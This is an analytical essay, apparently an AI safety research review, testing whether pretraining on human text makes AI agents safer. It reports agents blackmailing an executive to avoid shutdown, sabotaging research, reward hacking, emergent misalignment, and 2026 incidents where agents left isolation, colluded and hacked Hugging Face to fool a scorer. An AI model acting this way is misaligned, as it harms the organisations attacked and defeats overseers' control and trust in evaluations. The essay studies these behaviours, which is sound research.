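The researchers then tried to limit the damage by presenting hacking in the training prompt as compatible with good behaviour. Models that hacked under this prompt ended up about as well aligned as models that never hacked. The researchers also tried to teach the same idea beforehand, through synthetic documents. The model adopted the belief, defended it in debate and under adversarial prompting, and described its own hacking more favourably, but it still became misaligned once it learned to hack.

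That result fits poorly with the simplest reading of PSM, in which documents and prompts both supply evidence about the Assistant's character. A belief can be firm enough to survive a debate without determining how RL changes the model. But an opinion about hacking is much narrower than the values a model might absorb from human literature, so its failure does not show that those values would fail too.

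Hacking also does not always lead to general malice. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no extreme misalignment of this broad kind after either form of RL, and the design of the environments may partly explain why. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce the harm depending on that design, so a change of sign is a real possibility.

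### What a model falls back on

Further training can also push a model back towards what it learned first. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They measure it by compression, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. When new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier body of data changes inversely with the size of that body. If $N_p$ is the amount of pretraining data and $N_a$ the amount of alignment data, then roughly

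$$\frac{\text{change in fit to alignment data}}{\text{change in fit to pretraining data}} \approx \frac{N_p}{N_a}$$

Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training, which used 4 billion tokens of example conversations. Taken literally, the formula implies that a disturbance would affect these models' fit to the conversations nearly 140 times as much as their fit to the earlier data. Ji and colleagues found that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Their theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and they could not afford to check it systematically throughout training.

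Elasticity supports the idea that what a model learns from human text lasts, at least longer than what it learns in post-training. Whether this makes an agent safer depends on what it learned. Anthropic now thinks Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests largely because of gaps in its safety training, which was mostly chat without tools. When given tools in a fictional office scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In these tests, the pretraining prior outlasted the safety training and made the agent's behavior worse.

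The theory also gives defenders of the human-prior claim a reason to discount some unwelcome results. Baines and colleagues installed their charter with 190 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a full pretraining corpus, so elasticity predicts a fragile prior. Another of their experiments fits this prediction. They trained models on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated four of its rules and omitted four others. During fine-tuning, models of every size followed the omitted rules less and less. They may have been reverting to ordinary Python, which is common in pretraining data.

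But anyone who discounts the failures of small installed priors because they are too unlike the human prior must also discount their successes, including the 90% charter-following in the ambiguous trading game, as evidence for the human prior.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, compared the influence of the starting model with that of later feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preference data with two methods, which made eight combinations. One method, PPO, is a form of RL. The other, DPO, learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. At regular points in training, they asked each model what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They then fitted the answers to a formula from research on human politeness:

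$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three weights represent how much the speaker cares about conveying accurate information, about the listener's feelings, and about appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The weight on information was higher for Qwen than for Llama, whichever data and method the researchers used. Feedback data that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness raised the weight on feelings. Murthy and colleagues concluded that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the choice of feedback or method.

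This resembles a plateau, but another measure in the study does not. That measure is the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). Under PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended near 0.7. Under DPO, Qwen came close to 1 while Llama remained more balanced. A difference between the starting models disappeared under RL (PPO) but persisted under DPO, much as the effect of the charter persisted better under imitation than under RL.

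Both models had been post-trained by their makers before the study began, so the differences between them cannot be attributed to pretraining alone. The researchers also made only one pass through each dataset. Tact about cakes is very different from refusing to sabotage a company, so the study is mainly useful as a way of measuring the curve.

### Drawing out abilities or creating them

How long an inherited advantage can last depends partly on whether RL mostly elicits abilities, so that the model does often what it could already do occasionally, or creates abilities that the base model did not have.

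Byrnes cites research that gave base models a thousand attempts at each problem, and the results favour elicitation. A model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in a thousand, because $1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95$. RL that raises this success rate to nearly 100% makes an enormous practical difference without adding anything to what the model can already do. Guo and colleagues' work on encryption schemes also gives elicitation some support, while Donoway and colleagues' work on chess puzzles is evidence for creation. Marks and colleagues, who cite both studies, describe the question as very poorly understood.

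Even if RL only elicits behaviours the model can already produce, the safety advantage of a human prior may not last. RL can reinforce only actions that the model tries, so a prior can protect an agent by making misbehaviour so rare that it never occurs during training. Suppose that on tasks that reward cheating, the model with the human prior cheats once in a million attempts and the control once in a thousand. In a run of 100,000 attempts, the control will almost certainly cheat at least once, while the other model has about a 10% chance of doing so. In a run of 10 million attempts, both almost certainly will. The safety gap would be large after the shorter run and could vanish after the longer one.

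This mechanism would also explain why only some of Jose and Stastny's runs became misaligned. The control in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment had even less to discover, because it already answered 8% of the disguised harmful requests before RL began to reward those answers.

The two accounts predict different effects from changing the pretraining text. If RL elicits cheating, removing descriptions of cheating from that text should make a model take longer to learn to cheat, and the cheating should resemble things people do. If RL creates cheating, two equally able models should find the best-scoring cheat at about the same time, regardless of what their pretraining text contained about human conduct, and the cheat may have no human precedent. An experimenter could count the attempts each model makes before it cheats on half the tasks. A tenfold difference would be strong evidence that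 the text matters even under hostile RL. A negligible difference, with enough repeated runs to rule out a larger one, would count against the causal version in that setting.

Donoway's result weakens one reason for believing PSM, that post-training adds little, but it does not show that RL produces goals of its own. A model might gain a skill without its character changing, just as a person can learn chess without becoming ruthless.

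### More RL, and data people never handle

Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training. Their other main reason is that reusing a human-like character is a simple way to earn the reward, but this is true only while the training tasks suit such a character.

They think this reason might fail for agents trained in very unfamiliar settings, such as interpreting industrial sensor readings, working with genomic data or directly running physical infrastructure across hundreds of factories. No person handles such data directly, so no character in the text shows the model how. But they are unsure of this, because each generation of models also learns from writing about earlier AI systems, which may gradually supply a character for work that no human does.

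They say that PSM did not seem to become a weaker guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially. They call this an intuitive judgement and give no measurements. They also use the theory in their own work and might not notice a slow decline. Their judgement mainly concerns the amount of training, because assistants in 2025 still worked mostly with text, code and images that people can understand. They consider it plausible that PSM will remain as useful as it has been, and also plausible that it will become much less useful.

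Their argument implies a sharper prediction that they do not make. Researchers could train copies of a model with the human-derived prior, and copies of a control, by RL on office work. They could train other copies of both on controlling an industrial plant from raw sensor readings, using the same amount of computation and the same proportion of tasks that reward falsifying a result. If unfamiliar data weaken the influence of human characters, the safety gap should shrink more after the sensor training. Tests of the Assistant's character in conversation should also become worse at predicting what the agent does in the plant.

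The result might look like this, with invented rates:

| RL tasks | Control | Human prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Sensor control | 25% | 22% | 3 points |

The quantity of interest is the 12-point difference between the gaps. It combines four uncertain rates, so it needs more runs than a single gap does. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the number of runs per cell for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

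$$n = \frac{4 \times 5^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{12^2} \approx 5.4$$

or 6 after rounding up, which makes 24 runs in all. The researchers would also have to check that months of valve readings had not left an agent unable to carry out the harmful action when told to.

If the gaps were equal after both kinds of training, and were measured precisely enough to rule out a difference of several points, that would count against the idea that unfamiliar data weaken the prior. If both gaps closed at high rates of misbehaviour, the claim that the advantage persists would fail even for office work, where human characters should be most useful.

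## Does human-like misbehaviour support the claim or refute it?

A misbehaviour rate counts all kinds of bad actions together, but the kind of action can be a clue to its cause. People lie, cheat, blackmail and seize power, and they write about it at length. A model that learned its motives from human text could have learned those habits too. So when an agent blackmails someone much as a cornered employee might, this is some evidence that human text governs its behaviour, and also evidence that the agent isn't safe.

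Suppose three hypotheses about an agent are equally likely: (1) human text governs it and makes it safe, (2) human text governs it and gives it human vices, or (3) something else governs it, such as a drive for high scores learned in RL. Suppose also that a test would produce human-like misbehaviour with probability 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1 under these hypotheses, respectively. If the misbehaviour occurs, their probabilities become 11%, 67% and 22%. Confidence that human text governs the agent rises from 67% to 78%, while confidence that it makes the agent safe falls from 33% to 11%. A defender who reports only the rise is no longer defending the claim that human text makes the agent safe.

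The directional version of the claim could survive evidence of human-like misbehaviour, because human vices may be milder than those of an agent trained without human text. Marks and colleagues see an advantage in familiar vices, since human writing gives auditors many examples to use when searching a network for deception or resentment. But showing that human vices are milder would require a control agent trained without human text.

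Misbehaviour is stronger evidence of human-derived priors when it is pointless and has a recognisable human precedent. Cheating on an impossible task is weaker evidence, because it would help any system pass, whatever text it had learned from. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and prefilled the start of its reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it very implausible that training rewarded this answer, but paperclip-making is a stock obsession of AI systems in takeover stories. Because the prefilled words already mentioned a secret goal, the result shows where the model gets one when prompted, but not that it pursues one.

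### A villain from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a striking case of pointless malice, the original example of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, although nothing in the coding examples rewarded such answers.

The simplest rival to the human-prior account predicts that a model trained on insecure code will learn to write it and otherwise stay the same. The persona selection model (PSM) predicts that this training will also make the Assistant malicious elsewhere, because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious. Models trained this way did act maliciously elsewhere, which fits PSM, though Marks and colleagues stated the theory after this result.

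Two other rival explanations are stronger. One is that any such fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The other is that a model was instructed to write the bad answers, and a model trained on full written answers could pick up the spirit of that instruction.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. For instance, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had no safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training cannot be the main explanation.

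Wang and colleagues then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. Broad misalignment appeared again, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest that general malice is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

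They searched for that representation with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, and strengthened each in turn to see which made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and is also strongly active on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Adding the feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

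If fine-tuning had created a new kind of malice, the feature behind it should not have come from human text. But Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so it was poorly suited to finding new features. The steering results show that a feature learned from human text causes much of the misbehaviour, but they don't show how much has other causes.

Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm, satire or irony, including one for comically terrible advice, so a model that recommends robbing a bank may be imitating a humorist as much as a criminal. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions, while one of the satire features produced more false statements. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like any single feature. The misbehaviour still looks learned from people, but it is messier than a model selecting one character.

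In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that steering a single such feature could raise misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned open-weight models, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

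This is good evidence that human text supplies the character that appears in emergent misalignment, and it counts against the idea that human text is safe to learn from. The evidence would be stronger if someone removed stories about villains from the training data and retrained the model. If those stories matter, the retrained model should need more bad examples before it turns malicious. The four models that Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful advice don't test this, because the filter used on their training data targeted writing about AI and left most human villains in place.

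Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to cut the corrupted GPT-4o model's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. This recovery could reflect the priors GPT-4o learned from human text, or it could reflect OpenAI's post-training, which the model went through before it was corrupted. Repeating the repair on a corrupted model that never had safety training would help to distinguish these explanations.

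Bad training does not always make a model broadly malicious. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues found wider harmful effects from reward hacking. A defender of the human-prior account could call either result human-like, because some people are malicious and others cheat at work and lie about it without wishing anyone harm. The defender would have to specify in advance which kind of person each kind of training should produce.

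### Permission to misbehave

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on bad behaviour while the prompt explicitly asks for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. PSM predicts that training a model to write insecure code on request should not make the Assistant malicious, since a helpful person might do the same. An account on which only the model's outputs matter predicts the same damage whether or not the prompt asks for insecure code.

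In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction, the models showed no broad misalignment. This refutes the view that only the outputs in the training data matter.

However, the misalignment had not disappeared. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. The effect of "You write secure code" is hard to reconcile with PSM, because a request for secure code is not evidence of malice. It seems more likely that the models had associated the bad behaviour with any prompt that resembled their training. An agent like this could pass a safety test under its usual instructions but misbehave when a user mentions programming.

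Another explanation doesn't involve characters. If a prompt already makes the model behave badly, training on bad behaviour changes the model little, so little of that behaviour remains once the prompt is removed. Wichers and colleagues tested this idea with harmless traits in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model to give playful, brief replies, but asked for brevity during training. Afterwards the model was almost as playful as one trained without the request, but hardly briefer than before training. Brevity doesn't suggest a bad character, so the prompt didn't need to rule one out. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it. In some cases, training pushed the trait below its original level.

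The two explanations make different predictions when a prompt gives an innocent reason for bad behaviour but hardly changes what the model does. PSM predicts that such a prompt will still protect the model, because the reason changes what the behaviour implies about the Assistant. The other explanation predicts little protection. Suitable prompts should not be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out misalignment often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests, though "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

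### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models from several developers act as email agents in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the company's messages that an executive is planning to shut it down and is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

The human-prior account can explain the blackmail, because human writing contains many blackmailers. A rival account can explain it without referring to the training text. A system that is trying to complete almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down, and threatening to reveal the affair is the obvious way to do that. Since both accounts predict blackmail, observing it does little to show which is right. The same is true of a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for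 maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as either an unscrupulous human manager or any competent profit-maximiser would.

A better test would give the agent the same incentive in different stories. In one version, the agent could prevent its replacement by threatening to expose the affair. In another, it could do so by changing a routine configuration setting that it has no permission to touch, with the same chance of success. If the agent is acting out a familiar plot, it should misbehave more often in the first version. If it is only protecting its ability to finish the task, it should misbehave about equally often in both, provided it understands both options equally well.

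Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when it was given another name. A change of incentive cannot explain this, which is already a hint that the story matters. Post-training had probably attached good behaviour to the name Claude.

Results from newer models are hard to use as evidence about motives, because training on near-copies of the blackmail test can reduce blackmail without improving behaviour elsewhere. The test is also famous, so later models' training data may include descriptions of it. A newer model that never resorts to blackmail in the original scenario may have better motives, or it may only have learned the expected response to that scenario. New scenarios that developers have never trained on would be more informative.

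### Real breaches in 2026

Agents have now misbehaved outside simulations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated got onto the internet while it was testing several models' hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

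The agents' instructions allowed only one specified route to a solution. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

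The incident counts heavily against the sufficient version of the human-prior claim. These models had learned from an enormous amount of human text, yet they broke into another company's systems. A defender can point out that about 95% of the agents were an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI also had Wijk and colleagues redact some details of that model's training, so it may have had less training in good behaviour than a finished product. But most of the remaining 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking, but the sufficient version is about how the model itself behaves.

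Turning the incident into a misbehaviour rate is harder. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, about 2% joined the attack. But most never found the message board, and of the 533 agents active on it as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined in. The higher figure is closer to the rate among agents that had the opportunity. The agents also read each other's messages and copied each other's methods, so their decisions were not independent, and the episode is statistically closer to one very bad trial than to hundreds.

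The incident provides almost no evidence about the causal version of the claim. Nobody ran the same evaluation with equally capable agents that had learned from different text, so we can't compare their safety. Without human text, the agents might have behaved better, worse or the same.

Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Three cases in 141,000 is about 0.002%, but most of those runs presumably had no internet access, so this figure may greatly understate the risk in runs that did.

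All three models wrongly believed that they were still inside a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. An attack on what a model takes for a practice target is weak evidence of bad motives, but the breaches were real. Whether they count against the sufficient version of the claim depends on whether "safe" refers to an agent's intentions or its actions. A defender of that version should choose a definition before the next incident.

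### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

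Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels, which could overlap, recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, an interest in task solutions or other agents' records for 89, and a wish to help other agents for 21. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, the same model that took part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

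OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for answers, and describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver. On either reading, the agents were trying to pass. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

There is a good case that RL produced this behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Score-seeking can also arise without training on human text. In OpenAI's example, an old game-playing agent was supposed to finish a boat race but instead went round collecting the same targets for points. The agents in July also put great effort into fooling an automated scorer but rarely thought about how to hide from people, which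 human cheats usually worry about.

Other behaviour looked more human. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. Agents recruiting volunteers for this sometimes appealed to commitments and honour. One agent excused the attack by saying "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that cared only about its own score would not usually sacrifice it, though some of these agents reasoned that they had little left to lose. Training may also explain the cooperation. OpenAI had trained its models to work in groups and believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training.

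The aim most likely came from RL, and many of the excuses came from human text. This fits poorly with the forecast by Marks and colleagues that dangerous behaviour will come from traits like megalomania, paranoia or resentment, since none of these was prominent in the reasons investigators reported. It fits PSM better if a conscientious worker who cannot admit defeat also counts as a dangerous character.

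The investigation could not settle this question because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the behaviour's origins in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" drove the agents in serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

### Rating misbehaviour blind

After an incident, almost anyone can find a human story that fits it. To guard against this, raters who don't know what the agent did could read a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, then estimate how likely a person in the agent's position would be to take each one. Researchers would then compare these estimates with what the agent did. Its action would count as human-like if raters had given it a 40% chance, but not if they had given it 1%.

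A second group could judge actions that had already happened. The researchers would first rewrite each record in the same flat prose and remove exclamations, names and any sign of which system was acting, because a model trained on human text will sound human whatever drives its actions. They would mix in records of people facing similar temptations and of game-playing agents not trained on text. The group would then say which actions a person with ordinary motives might have taken, without knowing the source of any record.

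The raters would also have to agree more often than chance would lead them to. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters each call 80% of the actions human-like and give the same label to 85% of all the actions. They would agree on 68% by chance alone ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so kappa is only about 0.53.

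Even reliable ratings may be weak evidence, because people cheat in so many ways that resemblance to a person proves little. Suppose raters call 90% of actions human-like when the actions are known to come from human characters, as with models fine-tuned into villains, and 60% when they come from RL without human text. A "human-like" rating then multiplies the odds of a human source by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6), while a "not human-like" rating divides them by 4 (0.1/0.4), so actions that don't seem human-like are more informative.

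Strange behaviour can also mislead, because a model may be playing a human-like character badly. Raters would need to judge separately whether the agent had understood its situation. Agents also work with software that people designed for people, which leaves them few ways to act that no person has tried. An agent that hacks purely to raise its score may look just like a human hacker, because both can exploit the same weaknesses.

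## How null and mixed results are explained away, and when that is legitimate

The simple prediction is that adding documents about misaligned AI to a model's training data will make it misbehave more. When Tice and colleagues tried this, the model did misbehave slightly more on the article questions before post-training. After post-training, it misbehaved less than the model trained on unfiltered data, 21% of the time against 34%. It misbehaved less under all four system prompts they tried, so the wording of one prompt can't explain the result.

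They suggest that meeting bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to remove. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had proposed something similar in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, after finding that small models trained partly on toxic forum posts were more toxic at first but easier to clean up. (This is not the group behind the cheese experiment.)

The suggestion may be right, but anyone who holds it alongside the original hypothesis can explain either outcome. They can say that the documents taught the model to misbehave if it ends up worse, or made the misbehaviour easier to remove if it ends up better. Unless someone says beforehand when each effect should be stronger, no result of adding such documents can count against their view.

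Later readers may also miss the reversal. Marks and colleagues cite the study as finding that more descriptions of malign AI in pretraining make the finished assistant more malign. That is true of the versions given the documents only late in training, which misbehaved about 42% of the time after post-training, but not of the version given them throughout.

### Mistakes no character would make

Some results also fit poorly with the persona selection model (PSM), which predicts that an assistant will behave like a person or some other familiar character. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Attackers can search automatically for near-gibberish strings that make some models comply with harmful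 requests, though such strings would hardly persuade a person.

Marks and colleagues address these cases by imagining a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong. Or the author may have wanted the character to be right but been unable to write it that way, perhaps because they didn't know the boiling point. The line may instead serve some purpose other than portraying the character, such as sending readers a coded message in the digits, and only this last explanation counts against PSM.

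One proposed explanation is that most of the odd mistakes come from the model's own limits. In the arithmetic case, the model may predict both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to very simple yes/no questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions, and then fail to combine the two predictions. The gibberish strings would also change the Assistant's behaviour by exploiting faults in the model.

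These are reasonable guesses, but "the model portrayed the character badly" could explain away any inhuman behaviour. Some checks would make it a better explanation. If the model cannot count letters, every character it plays should miscount them, including a careful proofreader. If the proofreader counts correctly, the model has the ability, and the mistake needs another explanation. An error would be good evidence for the third reading if the model can avoid it, no character would make it, and it satisfies a faulty grader.

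Attackers choose the strings to make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and PSM predicts that a reply with that opening will go on to comply. Researchers could write the same opening into the reply without using the string. If the string produces much more compliance than the opening alone, this part of the explanation fails. The comparison to a drunken author suggests another test, because drink impairs several abilities at once. If a string removed refusals but left the Assistant's honesty, tone and competence intact, its effect would look less like a general impairment.

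### Explanations that blame the data

A defender of the human-prior claim can explain almost any null or unwelcome result in one of eight ways: the data were not human enough, the model imitated the wrong humans, there was too much RL, there was too little RL, the model was too small, the test was artificial, the model knew it was being tested, or the agent reacted to pressure as a person would. Suppose each explanation independently had a one-in-five chance of seeming plausible after a given result. At least one would then seem plausible 83% of the time ($1 - 0.8^8$), whether or not the claim is true. A plausible explanation therefore does very little to support the claim until someone checks it.

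Anyone who explains a null or mixed result by saying that the data were not human enough needs a measure of human-likeness that doesn't depend on how well the model behaved. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) offers a candidate measure that scores models on how closely they match human behaviour. With such a measure, researchers could rank training sets by human-likeness in advance and predict that the safety gap will be larger for the more human-like sets.

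That paper's main finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the excuse. Post-trained models match human behaviour less well than their base models do, across model families and sizes. Yet post-training lowered the misbehaviour rate in three of the four models that Tice and colleagues compared, so a model can evidently become safer while becoming less human-like.

The explanation that a model imitated the wrong humans is stronger if the defender specifies in advance which humans those are. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment are an obvious candidate. This explanation protects the causal version of the claim, but each use of it weakens the directional version, which requires the right humans to outweigh the wrong ones.

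Researchers sometimes explain a poor result by saying that the training data lacked something the model needed. On a test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the base model trained with most text about AI removed scored worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it knew too little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers drifted towards chance. The questions had told the model that it was an AI. If they are right, the difference should largely disappear when the same questions tell the model that it is a person.

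Baines and colleagues ran a check of this sort. Their midtraining documents included examples of dispatchers applying the charter, and they suspected that much of the benefit of midtraining came from these examples. For two clauses, they replaced the examples with an equal amount of general description and left the clauses out of the later fine-tuning. The benefit of midtraining on those clauses shrank in both models they tested. This confirmed their suspicion, and it counts against the view that reading about good principles is enough.

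### Explanations that blame the training or the model's size

Defenders of the claim can explain a null result by saying that there was too little RL, so post-training had not yet selected a decent character, or that there was too much, so it had overwritten one. Each explanation may be true of some experiment. A defender who uses both has to specify the range in which the human prior should help, such as 500 to 5,000 steps of a particular kind of training, and predict that someone else's experiment within that range will find a safety benefit from the prior.

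*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows how to test an explanation based on the amount of training. When its researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, as in the original study, but only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently across repeated runs. The misalignment appeared late, after a model had mostly learned the task, and the researchers attributed it to overtraining. If they were right, stopping earlier should preserve the skill without the misalignment. It did, although in some cases they had to stop when the model had made only 75–87% of its progress on the task. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

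This is a good explanation because it predicted what would happen in a new experiment. It fits less well with PSM, which implies that every insecure program should count as evidence about the Assistant from the start, so skill and malice should grow together. A defender could reply that the model learns the narrow habit first and infers its character later, but that would need to be tested separately.

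The 2 consistent models were among the largest of the 12, which fits the explanation that the others were too small. If that explanation is right, still larger open models will show the effect more reliably. Two models are a weak pattern, so testing this prediction matters more than the explanation's fit with the existing results.

Midtraining had no effect on the smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, probably because of the model's size, and it was fair of them to put its results in an appendix. But a small share of contradictory examples overrode the charter in models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, so small size is a poor explanation for the charter's fragility.

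The researchers acknowledge that the public methods they copied are probably worse than AI companies' own. Outsiders can't test this until a company publishes its methods, and until then it shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

### Explanations that blame the test

Every experiment in this field is artificial in some way, so anyone who dismisses a result on those grounds has to name the artificial feature and say what would happen without it. One could object that the result of the trading game depends on the price of the ship that the charter favours. Baines and colleagues tried a range of fixed prices for that ship. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter-trained model kept choosing it as the price rose. With 2% of contradictory examples, the model followed the charter less and less as the price rose. The effect of the contradictory examples therefore did not depend on one arbitrary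 price.

Tice and colleagues also checked their two-option questions by giving them to models they had deliberately corrupted with harmful advice. These models chose the misaligned option much more often than before, so the questions detect at least some real misalignment. A defender who still finds the questions too artificial must also give up, as evidence, the drop from 45% to 9% that they showed for documents about well-behaved AI.

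A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated, so recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, at least when someone has trained the model to respond that way.

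Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, $a$ its misbehaviour rate in those runs, and $b$ its rate in the others. The observed rate is then

$$r = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose the model recognises a realistic scenario as a test in 20% of runs and misbehaves in 12%, while it recognises a crude version in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 6%. These figures imply a misbehaviour rate of $a = 4\%$ when the model recognises the test and $b = 14\%$ when it doesn't. A third version that the model recognises half the time should then produce a rate of 9%. If the rate is 15%, recognition doesn't explain the difference. The calculation assumes that the versions differ only in how obvious the test is. It also requires a way to measure $q$, the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, such as a probe that detects signs of recognition in the network's activity.

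The sign of $b - a$ matters as much as its size. Defenders usually have to show that the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, while critics usually have to show that it behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. In the example, the critics would be right.

### Agents under pressure

A defender of the claim can read the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a human reaction to pressure, since people with impossible targets and cheating colleagues also cheat. There is some evidence that models react to pressure in human-like ways. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, a pattern that training is unlikely to have rewarded.

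It is easy to blame any failure on pressure after the fact. To test that explanation, researchers could give agents an impossible task and a button for reporting that it is impossible. Pressing the button would earn no points. Many people under pressure would welcome an honest way out, so the pressure explanation predicts that the button will sharply reduce cheating. An agent driven only by its score gains nothing from the button and should cheat about as often as it would without one. Researchers would also have to check that earlier training had not rewarded such reports.

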